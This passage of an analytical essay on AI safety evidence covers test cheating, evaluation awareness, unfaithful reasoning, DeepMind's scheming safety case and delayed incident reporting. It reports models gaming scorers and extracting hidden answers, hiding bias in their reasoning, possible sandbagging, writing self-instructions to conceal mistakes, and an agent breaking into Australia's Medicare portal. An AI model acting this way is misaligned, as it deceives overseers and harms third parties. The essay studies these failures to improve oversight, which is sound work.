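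People who use published results can also miss a gap that has been disclosed. METR stated in its post that it had estimated most of the human completion times for its longest tasks, but its confidence intervals didn't include the resulting uncertainty. Somebody who saw only the chart would probably think the intervals covered all of the uncertainty.

Bengio and colleagues list several gaps in knowledge about managing AI risks. Researchers lack good evidence on how to measure the severity, prevalence and timing of emerging risks, and on how far safeguards reduce them in real use. They know little about how the risks vary between regions, especially in Asia, Africa and Latin America, or how well safeguards work for different users, including smaller companies. It is also unclear how to get developers and others to adopt protective measures, how fully companies keep their voluntary commitments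 and what prevents them from doing so.

Most of these gaps concern what happens inside companies or after release, so more laboratory tests would fill few of them. Some of the evidence may already exist but not have reached policymakers, which would make it undelivered rather than missing. For example, a company's managers probably know which of its commitments they are struggling to meet.

### What developers test and publish

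Most leading developers now test new models for at least some of the abilities that could help a system escape human control. More than two dozen companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by December 2025. At least 20 developers had also published reports on their risk management under a G7 framework.

These disclosures are hard to compare. Ulurmak and Kurban found no single, broad safety protocol that developers applied consistently across frontier models. Companies test different kinds of attack, allow different numbers of attempts and use different judges to decide whether an attack succeeded. A model that resists ten attempts may fail on the thousandth, so two models with the same reported percentage can have very different levels of protection. After an exploratory audit of ten models, Ulurmak and Kurban recommended reporting capability, behaviour under attack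 and openness separately rather than combining them into one safety score.

AI companies also differ in how much they publish. Naam complained in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic had not released data as detailed as OpenAI's on AI use inside the company.

### What "cannot rule out" means

In early August 2026, OpenAI had to decide how to proceed, knowing that it lacked safety evidence on Astra, a model it had not yet released. After a few days of tests, its staff could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this on 7 August, while the company was still assessing the model.

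Tests can show that a model has crossed a threshold, show that it falls well short, or be inconclusive. Under an ordinary rule, an inconclusive result leaves the model in the lower category and work continues. When a developer applies the threshold as a precaution, an inconclusive result puts the model in the higher category until someone shows that it doesn't belong there.

OpenAI applied "cannot rule out" to Astra because the model had already performed strongly in preliminary tests, whereas the company had assessed the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol as below the Critical level. This use was narrower than the literal meaning, which would cover any model that nobody had tested. A precautionary threshold therefore still depends on someone, in this case the developer, deciding how much suspicion is enough.

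OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security rules. It also extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent (a system that acts on its own), including in training and evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards. On 18 August, OpenAI still described the evidence as preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

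By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to conclude that Astra met the Critical threshold. It had said 25 days earlier that it couldn't rule this out. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that some of the answers had leaked into the training data. It therefore built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. On that test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by experts, it also built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a web page.

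The precaution was well judged in that case, but unclear results don't always become clear. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues still found it difficult to say how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, would hinder novices. A precautionary label allows time to collect evidence, but it doesn't ensure that anyone does so.

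Once OpenAI had determined what Astra could do, it needed evidence that the model's safeguards were good enough. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. A statistical rule of thumb is that if something never happens in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. After 100 trials with no attempts, the rate could still be about 3%, and that limit would apply only to situations like the ones tested. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

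### Who should have to produce the evidence

There is a good case for making the developer show that a model is safe enough. The developer has the model, can pay for the tests and earns money from the release, while other people bear much of the risk. If everyone treats a lack of evidence as a sign of safety, a developer can make its model look safer by testing it less.

Critics can reply that a strict burden of proof would keep every general-purpose model off the market, because no test can show that such a model will never cause serious harm. It would also delay the models' benefits. OpenAI argues that advanced models should help defenders find security flaws before attackers do, which is a fair point, although the company has an obvious interest in making it.

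A more workable rule is to ask for more evidence as the warning signs get stronger and the possible harm gets worse. OpenAI did roughly this with Astra. The approach works best when somebody has defined a threshold and run a preliminary test. It is much weaker when no valid test exists, and it doesn't help with dangers nobody has thought of.

Holding a model back is therefore only a partial remedy, and the others also have limits. The Centre for Future Generations wants governments to fund research on measuring AI safety because it thinks the industry is unlikely to fund enough. Research is the obvious answer where tests don't exist or have reached their ceiling, but it is slow. About ten months passed between METR's January suite and its November update. According to Newsroom America, METR's original plot indicated that time horizons doubled every four months. At that rate, the best models'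 horizons would have grown roughly fivefold between the two releases.

Laws could require developers to run tests that already exist. This would help where companies skip tests to save time or avoid bad news, though regulators would first have to choose a common protocol. Regulators would also have to keep changing the protocol, because developers who know exactly which test they must pass can tune their models to pass it without making them safer.

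Wider monitoring can reveal problems that no tester thought to look for. But it finds them while the model is already in use, and some could do harm before anyone has time to respond.

### Learning from use

The most awkward objection to waiting for safety evidence is that some of it comes only from use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. A hospital that had to know about those answers before anyone used the models might have waited indefinitely.

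OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates from the company's own research records that AI agents in October completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. By type of work, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

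Naam takes such figures as proof that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do. The comparison isn't quite fair, because METR tests self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success and warns that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't equal a day's work by an experienced employee. But OpenAI could hardly have predicted the difference between 79% and 25% from a time horizon. It discovered this difference by letting its researchers use the agents.

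Advocates of caution can answer that a company can learn about a model without releasing it to everyone. In a staged release, the company gives the model to a small group, watches what happens and then gives more people access. OpenAI planned to give access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a few testers first and to other defenders later, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. A company can also withdraw a model as long as it runs on the company's own computers.

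This is a strong reply, but a small trial is likely to miss rare harms. If something goes badly wrong once in 100,000 uses, a trial of 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of missing it. The early users may also be unrepresentative, since a company that selects trustworthy testers learns little about what criminals would do. Other problems appear only at scale, for instance when thousands of businesses depend on one model and so share its flaws.

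Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't recall copies after a bad result. Even a model that stays on the company's computers can do damage at the earliest stage, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. A stage works as a test only if some result would stop the next one. On 1 September OpenAI said who would get Astra's advanced abilities first and who would follow, but not what finding would make it halt the expansion.

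## Mistaken evidence about AI safety

A company can run every test it planned, get good results and still be wrong about its model. A test may measure something other than the danger it is named after, or its scorer may mark wrong answers as correct. The model may behave differently because it recognises the test, or its written reasoning may omit what drove its behaviour. Even when a result is sound, people can conclude more from it than it supports.

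In March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania relied on an instrument that measured the wrong thing. A relief valve in the reactor's cooling system opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out because electric current had stopped reaching the mechanism that opened the valve. The operators thought this meant the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours before somebody closed a backup valve, and part of the reactor core melted.

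The light worked as designed, so checking the bulb and wiring would not have revealed a fault. AI tests can mislead people in the same way. For example, a test of whether a model understands its situation may only record whether it edits a particular file. Ulurmak and Kurban also warn that a model may score well because it saw the questions during training, or because the prompt's wording happened to suit it.

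### Cheating and faulty scorers

In June, METR (2026) had a scoring problem when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as improving results by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. It detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR thinks the wording of the prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

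The time horizon depends enormously on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model and its answers are the same in every row. An invented example shows how scoring can make so much difference. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks, of which it solves 40 honestly, cheats on 50 and fails 10. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if the testers discard those attempts and 90% if cheating counts as success. On the simple curve that relates success to task length, with β set to 1, the time horizon is

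h = t × P / (1 − P)

which gives about 11, 64 and 144 hours. When a model already succeeds most of the time, a small change in its success rate moves the horizon a long way.

Each of the three methods can bias the result. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes treats cheating as skill at the task, although breaking into the scoring system is also a skill, and arguably a more worrying one. Discarding the attempts biases the result if the model cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard, and it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

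METR considered none of the three figures robust, so it relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded from these that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That judgement may well be right, but it rests partly on the developer's own evidence. An executive who saw only the 11.3-hour figure would not have known how much it depended on the scoring.

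METR also had to find the cheating before deciding how to score it. If the testers in the invented example mistook ten cheating attempts for honest successes, their lowest estimate would rise from about 11 hours to 16.

When no program can check an answer, developers often ask another AI model to score it. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents a file of answers to grade. A single model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them to different models. Every agent gave higher marks to answers labelled as the work of more capable models. Anthropic's Claude Code also preferred answers labelled "Claude Opus 3" to those labelled "GPT-4o", while OpenAI's Codex preferred those labelled "GPT-4o" on one of two sets of answers.

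The agents mostly gave no sign in their reports that the labels had influenced them. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. A company could avoid this problem by hiding the labels, but it would have to suspect the problem first. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend checking AI graders against human judgements or tasks with verifiable answers, because otherwise one model's errors can confirm another's.

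### Models that recognise a test

Accurate scoring doesn't help much if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can reduce a test's sensitivity, which is the probability that it flags an unsafe system.

Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves in 20% of runs when it takes the situation for real, and never when it recognises a test. If it never recognises the test, ten runs have an 89% chance of catching it at least once. If it recognises the test 80% of the time, it misbehaves in only 4% of runs, and ten runs have a 34% chance of catching it. Testers who had put the chance that the model was unsafe at 10% should lower it to about 1% after ten clean runs of the unrecognised test, but only to about 7% after ten clean runs of the recognised one. (This assumes that a safe model always passes.)

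Models now mention tests more often. According to the forum review *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. In joint work from 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reportedly saw the rate rise from 2% to 20.6% during one training run.

These figures cover only the cases in which a model writes down that it suspects a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for the same recognition inside six open-weight models. They began with 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They recorded the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers a, for both prompts and averaged the differences:

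v = (1/16) × Σ (a_user − a_evaluator)

They could then score any new prompt by how far the model's activity pointed in direction v. A low score meant the prompt looked like a test.

They tested this probe on ordinary conversations and on questions from an honesty benchmark. Given one random prompt of each kind, the probe at its best layer in each model would rank the two correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models therefore represent some difference between the two kinds of prompt, but the probe makes many errors. Part of what it detects could be style, since people write differently in ordinary conversations than in benchmark questions.

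The researchers next collected 3,000 answers from each model and had another AI model rate, from 0 to 3, how clearly each answer showed awareness of a test. At least 93.9% of every model's answers scored zero. The ratings had little relation to the probe's scores, with correlations between -0.19 and 0.19. This is limited evidence against the probe, because when nearly every rating is zero there is little variation for it to predict. The researchers did show a causal connection in the models they experimented on, where pushing the internal activity towards the test-like side generally made the models mention tests more.

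One of the models, Olmo3-32B, also has published versions from several stages of training. The share of its answers rated above zero rose from 0.9% before fine-tuning to 6.1% in the final reasoning version, although most of those answers contained only weak or ambiguous signs of awareness.

It is less clear how much evaluation awareness changes behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. The prompts could explain both the mentions and the refusals, since an obviously dangerous request may look like a test and also deserve a refusal. The paper also cites stronger evidence from experiments in which a model's compliance with harmful requests changed when researchers altered its internal representation of being tested.

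Test awareness can make a model behave better or worse. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote in its reasoning that someone was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that someone was testing its boundaries. A safety team that suppresses every kind of test awareness therefore can't assume that it has removed a bias towards good behaviour. Other comparisons of open-weight models have found only small differences between answers that mention a test and answers that don't.

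The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that models recognised tests mainly because the task was implausible, and that the realism of the surrounding scenario mattered less. Adding convincing emails and company names may therefore achieve little if nobody would ask a model to do the task.

Testers can also decline to draw a conclusion. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that refused to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model too often stated that it was aware of being tested. This left the developer with missing evidence, but at least nobody could rely on a misleading assessment.

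### Reasoning that leaves out the reason

A model's chain of thought is unfaithful when it doesn't reflect what drove the answer. Researchers used to check for this by putting a hint in the prompt and seeing whether the model used the hint without mentioning it. Recent models often ignore such hints, so a good result on that check is now weaker evidence of faithfulness.

Betley and colleagues designed a different test. They asked models to estimate obscure quantities, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes, as accurately as possible. The prompt added that the user had a bet with a friend. In one version, an estimate above a threshold would send a donation to a good cause, and any other estimate would send it to a bad one. Another version reversed the causes. The threshold was the model's median answer when the prompt didn't mention a bet, so an unbiased model's estimates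 should favor the good cause about half the time.

They calculated the bias as

bias = 2 × (p − 0.5)

where p is the share of answers on the good side. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, which means that roughly 90% of their answers favoured the good cause. GPT-5.6 had the lowest bias among the frontier models, at 0.16, or 58% of its answers.

Gemini and Qwen models often admitted that they were aiming for an answer that would help the good cause. Claude models often wrote that they were ignoring the bet, even as they adjusted their estimates until they crossed the threshold. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 needed an answer below 40 million to help the good cause. It started at 54 million, moved down to 48 million, which it called its honest answer, then to 41 million, and settled on 36 million.

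A single answer of this kind can't show that the bet caused the change, because honest estimates also vary. The researchers therefore worked with proportions. If 80% of a model's answers must have been biased to produce the observed results, and only 30% contain an admission or hint of bias, then at least 50% were biased and contained neither. This method may understate undisclosed bias, because it assumes that every admission or hint appears in a biased answer.

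The experiment's bet is artificial, and the repeated mentions of the threshold could alert a careful reader even when the model denies being influenced. The researchers also developed the tasks mainly on Claude models, so the results don't rank models fairly. A model may show a low bias because it has a weaker preference about where the donation goes.

More realistic questions also produced a bias. When a user considering an investment asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude models gave lower probabilities if the investment was in Anthropic than if it was in another company. Their answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely disclosed that it had affected the estimate. This could be a problem for safety work, because a model that favours its developer may also be lenient when monitoring that developer's other models.

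Anthropic had reported in its system cards that recent Claude models were highly faithful and honest, with some exceptions. Betley and colleagues found violations in the same models on most of their tasks. Anthropic may have reported its own tests correctly, but a reader would have been mistaken to assume that they covered questions like these. Telling the models that a prompt was an evaluation also reduced the bias on average, so tests that models can recognise may understate the problem.

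Companies often publish only a summary of a model's reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.8, the summaries revealed more about the bias than the raw text did, so an outside researcher who had only the summaries would have overestimated how much the model disclosed.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI detected and shared internal incidents. METR found this somewhat reassuring because it suggested that people would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It also praised OpenAI for not training the model against its chain of thought, since such training could teach the model to hide its intentions. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

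METR's reasoning is plausible for clumsy misconduct. But people can't tell from the incidents they caught how many they missed, and they are most likely to have missed the subtle ones.

### DeepMind's case that Gemini could not scheme

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that it almost certainly couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. Their argument had two premises:

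1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. To support the second premise, DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and the model failed most of them. With this approach, DeepMind doesn't have to show that the model has no bad intentions, which would be much harder.

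In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examined the argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised DeepMind for publishing such an explicit argument, but concluded that it wouldn't justify deploying a model that might cause severe harm. Their critique of the tests has six parts.

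| Objection | The reviewers' argument |
| --- | --- |
| Sandbagging | The model may have failed on purpose, so its scores show only the least it can do |
| Narrow awareness tests | Nine of the eleven tests depend on noticing that a configuration file needs changing, which leaves about three distinct tests |
| Thin evidence on stealth | Only two of the five tests give meaningful support, and two others count weakly against DeepMind's claim |
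| Limits of black-box testing | Watching a system from outside can't establish the extremely low failure rates that dangerous systems need |
| Action and awareness | A model may understand its situation and choose not to act on it |
| Reliance on one kind of evidence | DeepMind used behavioural tests almost exclusively and didn't argue that they were enough |

If sandbagging occurred, it would do the most damage, because it would undermine the tests of both abilities. DeepMind had acknowledged the possibility, but Barrett and colleagues point out that the company neither ruled it out nor estimated how much it might matter. They also note that a model with even modest strategic awareness could have a reason to fail such tests.

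They don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro did so. A model that could sandbag but had only modest stealth would also pose no problem for DeepMind's argument, because by the first premise it couldn't cause severe harm. The dangerous case is a model that is very good at both and hides it. It would probably be easy for such a model to fail the tests deliberately, so its scores could look just like a harmless model's, and the tests therefore provide little evidence against this case. DeepMind would have to rely on other signs that Gemini wasn't so capable, such as poor results on ordinary tasks it had no reason to fail, and this will be harder with stronger models.

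The objection about black-box testing may be too broad. The reviewers cite failure probabilities of around one in a billion as typical for systems that can cause severe harm. By the 3/n rule of thumb, DeepMind would need three billion trials without a failure to show a rate that low, and no behavioural test of any AI model could meet that standard. This is a good reason not to rely on such tests alone, but it doesn't help distinguish a good test from a bad one.

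The complaint that the awareness tests were narrow is the hardest to answer, because it requires no speculation about what the model was hiding. The tests took place mostly in single sessions on a Linux computer, but a model in everyday use may learn about its situation from stored memories, other software or staff instructions. DeepMind's results could therefore be sound without justifying the broader conclusion that Gemini lacked the awareness that would matter in use. Barrett and colleagues found only weak support for that conclusion, and moderate support for the claim that Gemini didn't reliably show the behaviours in the tests.

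The reviewers also used two accidents to argue against the first premise. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Neither accident involved scheming or required stealth, but if an accidental change can get past ordinary controls, a deliberate one that looks accidental might too. Knight Capital is a weaker example than the reviewers suggest, because its losses were below the $1 billion they used to define severe harm.

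DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft of the review, but doesn't appear to have published a reply. It had conceded several of the review's points in advance, including that its comparisons with humans were few and noisy, and that AI agents might act too fast for people to oversee. It also expected the argument to hold only for Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors within four months. Later critics can therefore fault it for less, though the reviewers considered the time limit informal and wanted measurable conditions for when the argument would expire.

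Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card cited the safety case, but Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether it had contributed to the deployment decision or was only a research exercise. They also did not show that its conclusion was false. The safety case is therefore not a proven example of mistaken evidence, but it shows that a confident claim about a model can rest on fairly weak support.

### How to test a test

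The most direct way to measure a test's sensitivity is to plant faults and count how many it catches. A team could insert 50 known examples of cheating into the records a monitor reviews. If the monitor catches 45, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. The team should also include honest records, since a monitor that flags everything would have a sensitivity of 100%.

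Researchers can also plant faults in models. In an experiment published in 2025, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, did not. This is good evidence that planted faults can reveal differences between inspection methods. It is weaker evidence about faults that arise by themselves, because testers can plant only faults they have thought of, and faults trained in deliberately may be easier to find. Agents that falsify records add another difficulty, because a monitor may do well on intact records and badly on altered ones.

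In independent replication, another team repeats a test to see whether it gets the same result. Heidari and colleagues came close to this by rebuilding an existing probe from the same 16 pairs of prompts. They found a usable signal in all six models, but in some layers the probe did worse than chance. The best-known evidence that replication is needed comes from psychology, where a large project reported in 2015 that 36% of its repeated studies produced statistically significant results, compared with 97% of the originals.

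Replication is good at exposing flukes and errors in analysis, but not false assumptions that both teams share. Another laboratory repeating Boeing's pressure tests on a well-glued 737 fuselage would probably have got the same reassuring result. Repeating DeepMind's eleven awareness tests would likewise reveal little about the forms of awareness that the tests leave out.

Using different types of evidence can reduce the risk that every check depends on the same mistaken assumption. Suppose two checks each miss 20% of unsafe models. If their errors are independent, only 4% of unsafe models will pass both checks, but if they miss the same models, 20% will. A company might combine behavioural tests with probes of the model's internal activity, reports from everyday use and an examination of how staff trained and oversee it. Barrett and colleagues note that older safety-critical industries don't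 rely on product testing alone, but there is less direct evidence for any particular combination in AI. What Heidari's probe detected was only weakly related to what the models wrote, which could mean that the two methods capture different things or that both are noisy.

Assurance checklists prompt reviewers to ask questions they might otherwise skip, such as which version of the system the evidence covers and what would make the argument invalid. The DeepMind review suggests this is useful, but it had no comparison group. Many of the problems were evident on a first reading of the safety case, before the structured analysis began. Some early doubts were never followed up, including the concern that DeepMind had examined whether the model could scheme but not whether it was inclined to. A formal exercise in weighing the evidence helped two reviewers think, but they didn't find its output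 directly useful. The whole review took about four person-months, which is a long time for a company about to release a model.

The data on checklists are better in surgery, but the results are mixed. A 2009 study of eight hospitals found that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after surgeons adopted a safety checklist. A larger study in Ontario five years later found no significant reduction. A checklist probably works only if people use it to look for problems, which is much harder than filling in the boxes.

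Ulurmak and Kurban followed a simple rule that would guard against reading too much into a test result. When they recorded the result of an attack on a model's safeguards, they also recorded the model, the scorer, the attacker's access and the number of attempts. If a source left out such details, they kept only a narrower claim. A Capabilities Report could follow the same rule with little extra work, though Ulurmak and Kurban didn't test whether it improves decisions.

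Recorded forecasts test how well evaluators interpret the evidence. Before a release, evaluators write down how likely they think a specific failure is, and somebody later compares these probabilities with what happened. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An evaluator who gives a failure a 10% chance scores 0.01 if it doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does.

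In forecasting tournaments funded by the US intelligence community from 2011, training and teamwork made people's forecasts of world events more accurate. It is uncertain whether this would carry over to AI safety, because the worst failures are too rare to provide much feedback. Evaluators can still forecast smaller events, such as whether outside testers will get past a model's safeguards within a month. If an evaluator gives each of 20 models a 95% chance of holding out, about one should fail. If five fail, the chief executive has good reason to put less trust in the evaluator's next 95% forecast.

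## Undelivered evidence about AI safety

Evidence of danger can pass through five handovers on its way out of an AI company. The team that notices something tells a responder, the person on duty for such problems. The responder tells an executive, the executive tells the board, and the company tells governments and the public. Small losses at each step add up. If people pass on 90% of serious findings at each of the first three handovers, the board hears about 73% of them. If they pass on 70%, it hears about a third. (This treats the steps as independent. A finding that alarms one person will often alarm the next, so the real losses may be smaller.)

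The classic case of undelivered safety evidence is the space shuttle Challenger. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. They feared that freezing weather would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. NASA's booster managers objected, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, found that the officials who made the final decision to launch didn't know about the engineers' original recommendation, so for them the evidence was undelivered. Thiokol's managers did receive it and either misjudged or overrode it.

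The evidence had been easier to dismiss because discussion of the flight record centred on launches with damaged O-rings. Some of those launches took place in warm weather, so temperature looked unimportant. The commission later added the launches without damage. O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four launches with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

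In *Causes of Failures in Intra- and Inter-organizational Risk Information Transmission*, Chernov (2015) looked for similar failures in 45 disasters and five continuing risks, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and the subprime mortgage crisis. He also wrote a book of 25 case studies with Didier Sornette. Chernov identified more than 30 causes that recurred across countries and periods, and found that people had distorted risk information both by accident and on purpose. Like the accident investigations that Perrow criticised, his study concentrates on failures. He also warned against designing remedies for an "average organization", since industries differ. AI differs in that developers record much of what their models do, so the information often exists but is hard to find in the records.

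### From the team to a responder

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the break-in to the early morning of 19 June in Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

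The evidence therefore lay in OpenAI's records for up to 54 days. It was undelivered rather than missing if staff could reasonably have found it in June. They did find it once they looked, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), they looked only because of the attack on Hugging Face. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that by October the search was costing OpenAI more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 dedicated processors to review 50 petabytes of data. Undelivered still seems the better description, since a company with the money to train such agents can also pay to check what they did, but a smaller developer would have a stronger excuse.

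Some other incidents took less time to find, and some took longer. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri* reports that an unreleased model inserted unrelated instructions into its own task summaries on 18 July and that OpenAI discovered this on 9 August. In another case, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file in its answer. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* places such a case in October 2025. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives 25 May 2026 as the discovery date of what appears to be the same case, about seven months later.

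Staff can also notice a problem without knowing who should handle it. Mediafax describes models in training that used Artifactory, an internal OpenAI system, to read notes left by other runs and improve their own answers. A security team might care that the models had opened an unauthorised channel, an alignment team might care why they did so, and an evaluation team would have to worry that its results were no longer independent. When three teams have a reason to act, each can easily assume that another has done so. Naming one person to receive reports of anything odd prevents this, even if that person forwards most of them to others.

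### From the responder to an executive

An executive can't read every transcript, so responders write summaries. Suppose a responder writes that a model looked for a way out of its sandbox in three of 200 runs, and that reviewers disagreed about why. A manager shortens this to "three anomalies, no escape", and the weekly report to the chief executive records no security incidents. Each version is defensible as a summary of the one before, but the chief executive doesn't learn about the behaviour or the disagreement over it.

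Letting AI models write the summaries may not help. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that some of the summaries the model wrote for itself contained instructions to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour. One agent that couldn't find some historical figures proposed to invent plausible ones and admit this only if the user asked. Mediafax reports that such instructions appeared in 2.15% of the summaries OpenAI monitored in that training, compared with 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. The models wrote these summaries to continue their own work, not to brief managers, but a company would want to know that this behaviour doesn't carry over before it lets a model summarise incidents.

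Employees may also leave out a warning because they expect it to hurt them. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and the company released former employees from the promise. The agreements only restricted what people could say after leaving, but an employee with most of their savings in company shares might well have become more careful about what they told their managers too.

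In the summer of 2026, some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more widely at unauthorised activity by the company's agents. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected* says four people told Reuters that others in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted this. OpenAI called the claims about its legal team false. The company also missed signals between May and July, before and during the attack on Hugging Face. The New York Times has reported on warnings from employees.

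### From executives to the board

A board depends heavily on the executives it oversees to tell it what they are doing. Helen Toner, who sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. According to Toner, he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so it couldn't tell how well they worked.

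Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied that the company was disappointed to see Toner return to these issues. He pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had concluded that the old board didn't dismiss Altman over product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers.

This reply doesn't really answer Toner's claim. WilmerHale's conclusion concerned why the board acted, and the board could have received inaccurate information about safety even if that wasn't its main reason for acting. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't check what the review found about the accuracy of that information.

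Toner's examples also differ in how much they bear on safety. The launch of ChatGPT wasn't itself evidence that the system was dangerous, but a board that learns of a launch from Twitter can't ask for such evidence beforehand. The claim about safety processes is more serious. If Toner is right, accurate information went undelivered, and any director who believed the inaccurate version also relied on mistaken evidence. A board can reduce this risk by hearing directly from the people who run the tests, including at meetings the chief executive doesn't attend.

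### From the company to governments

OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach until 10 September, and the information then moved slowly through the government. Information Age reconstructed the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

| Date in 2026 (Australia) | What happened | Days since the previous entry |
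| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | OpenAI's agent breaks into the Medicare portal | – |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 29 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 1 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 4 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute have heard | 4 |

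Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the 29-day delay occurred because the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to anyone affected. He apologised and said OpenAI had learned that it was better to tell people even when it had only partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

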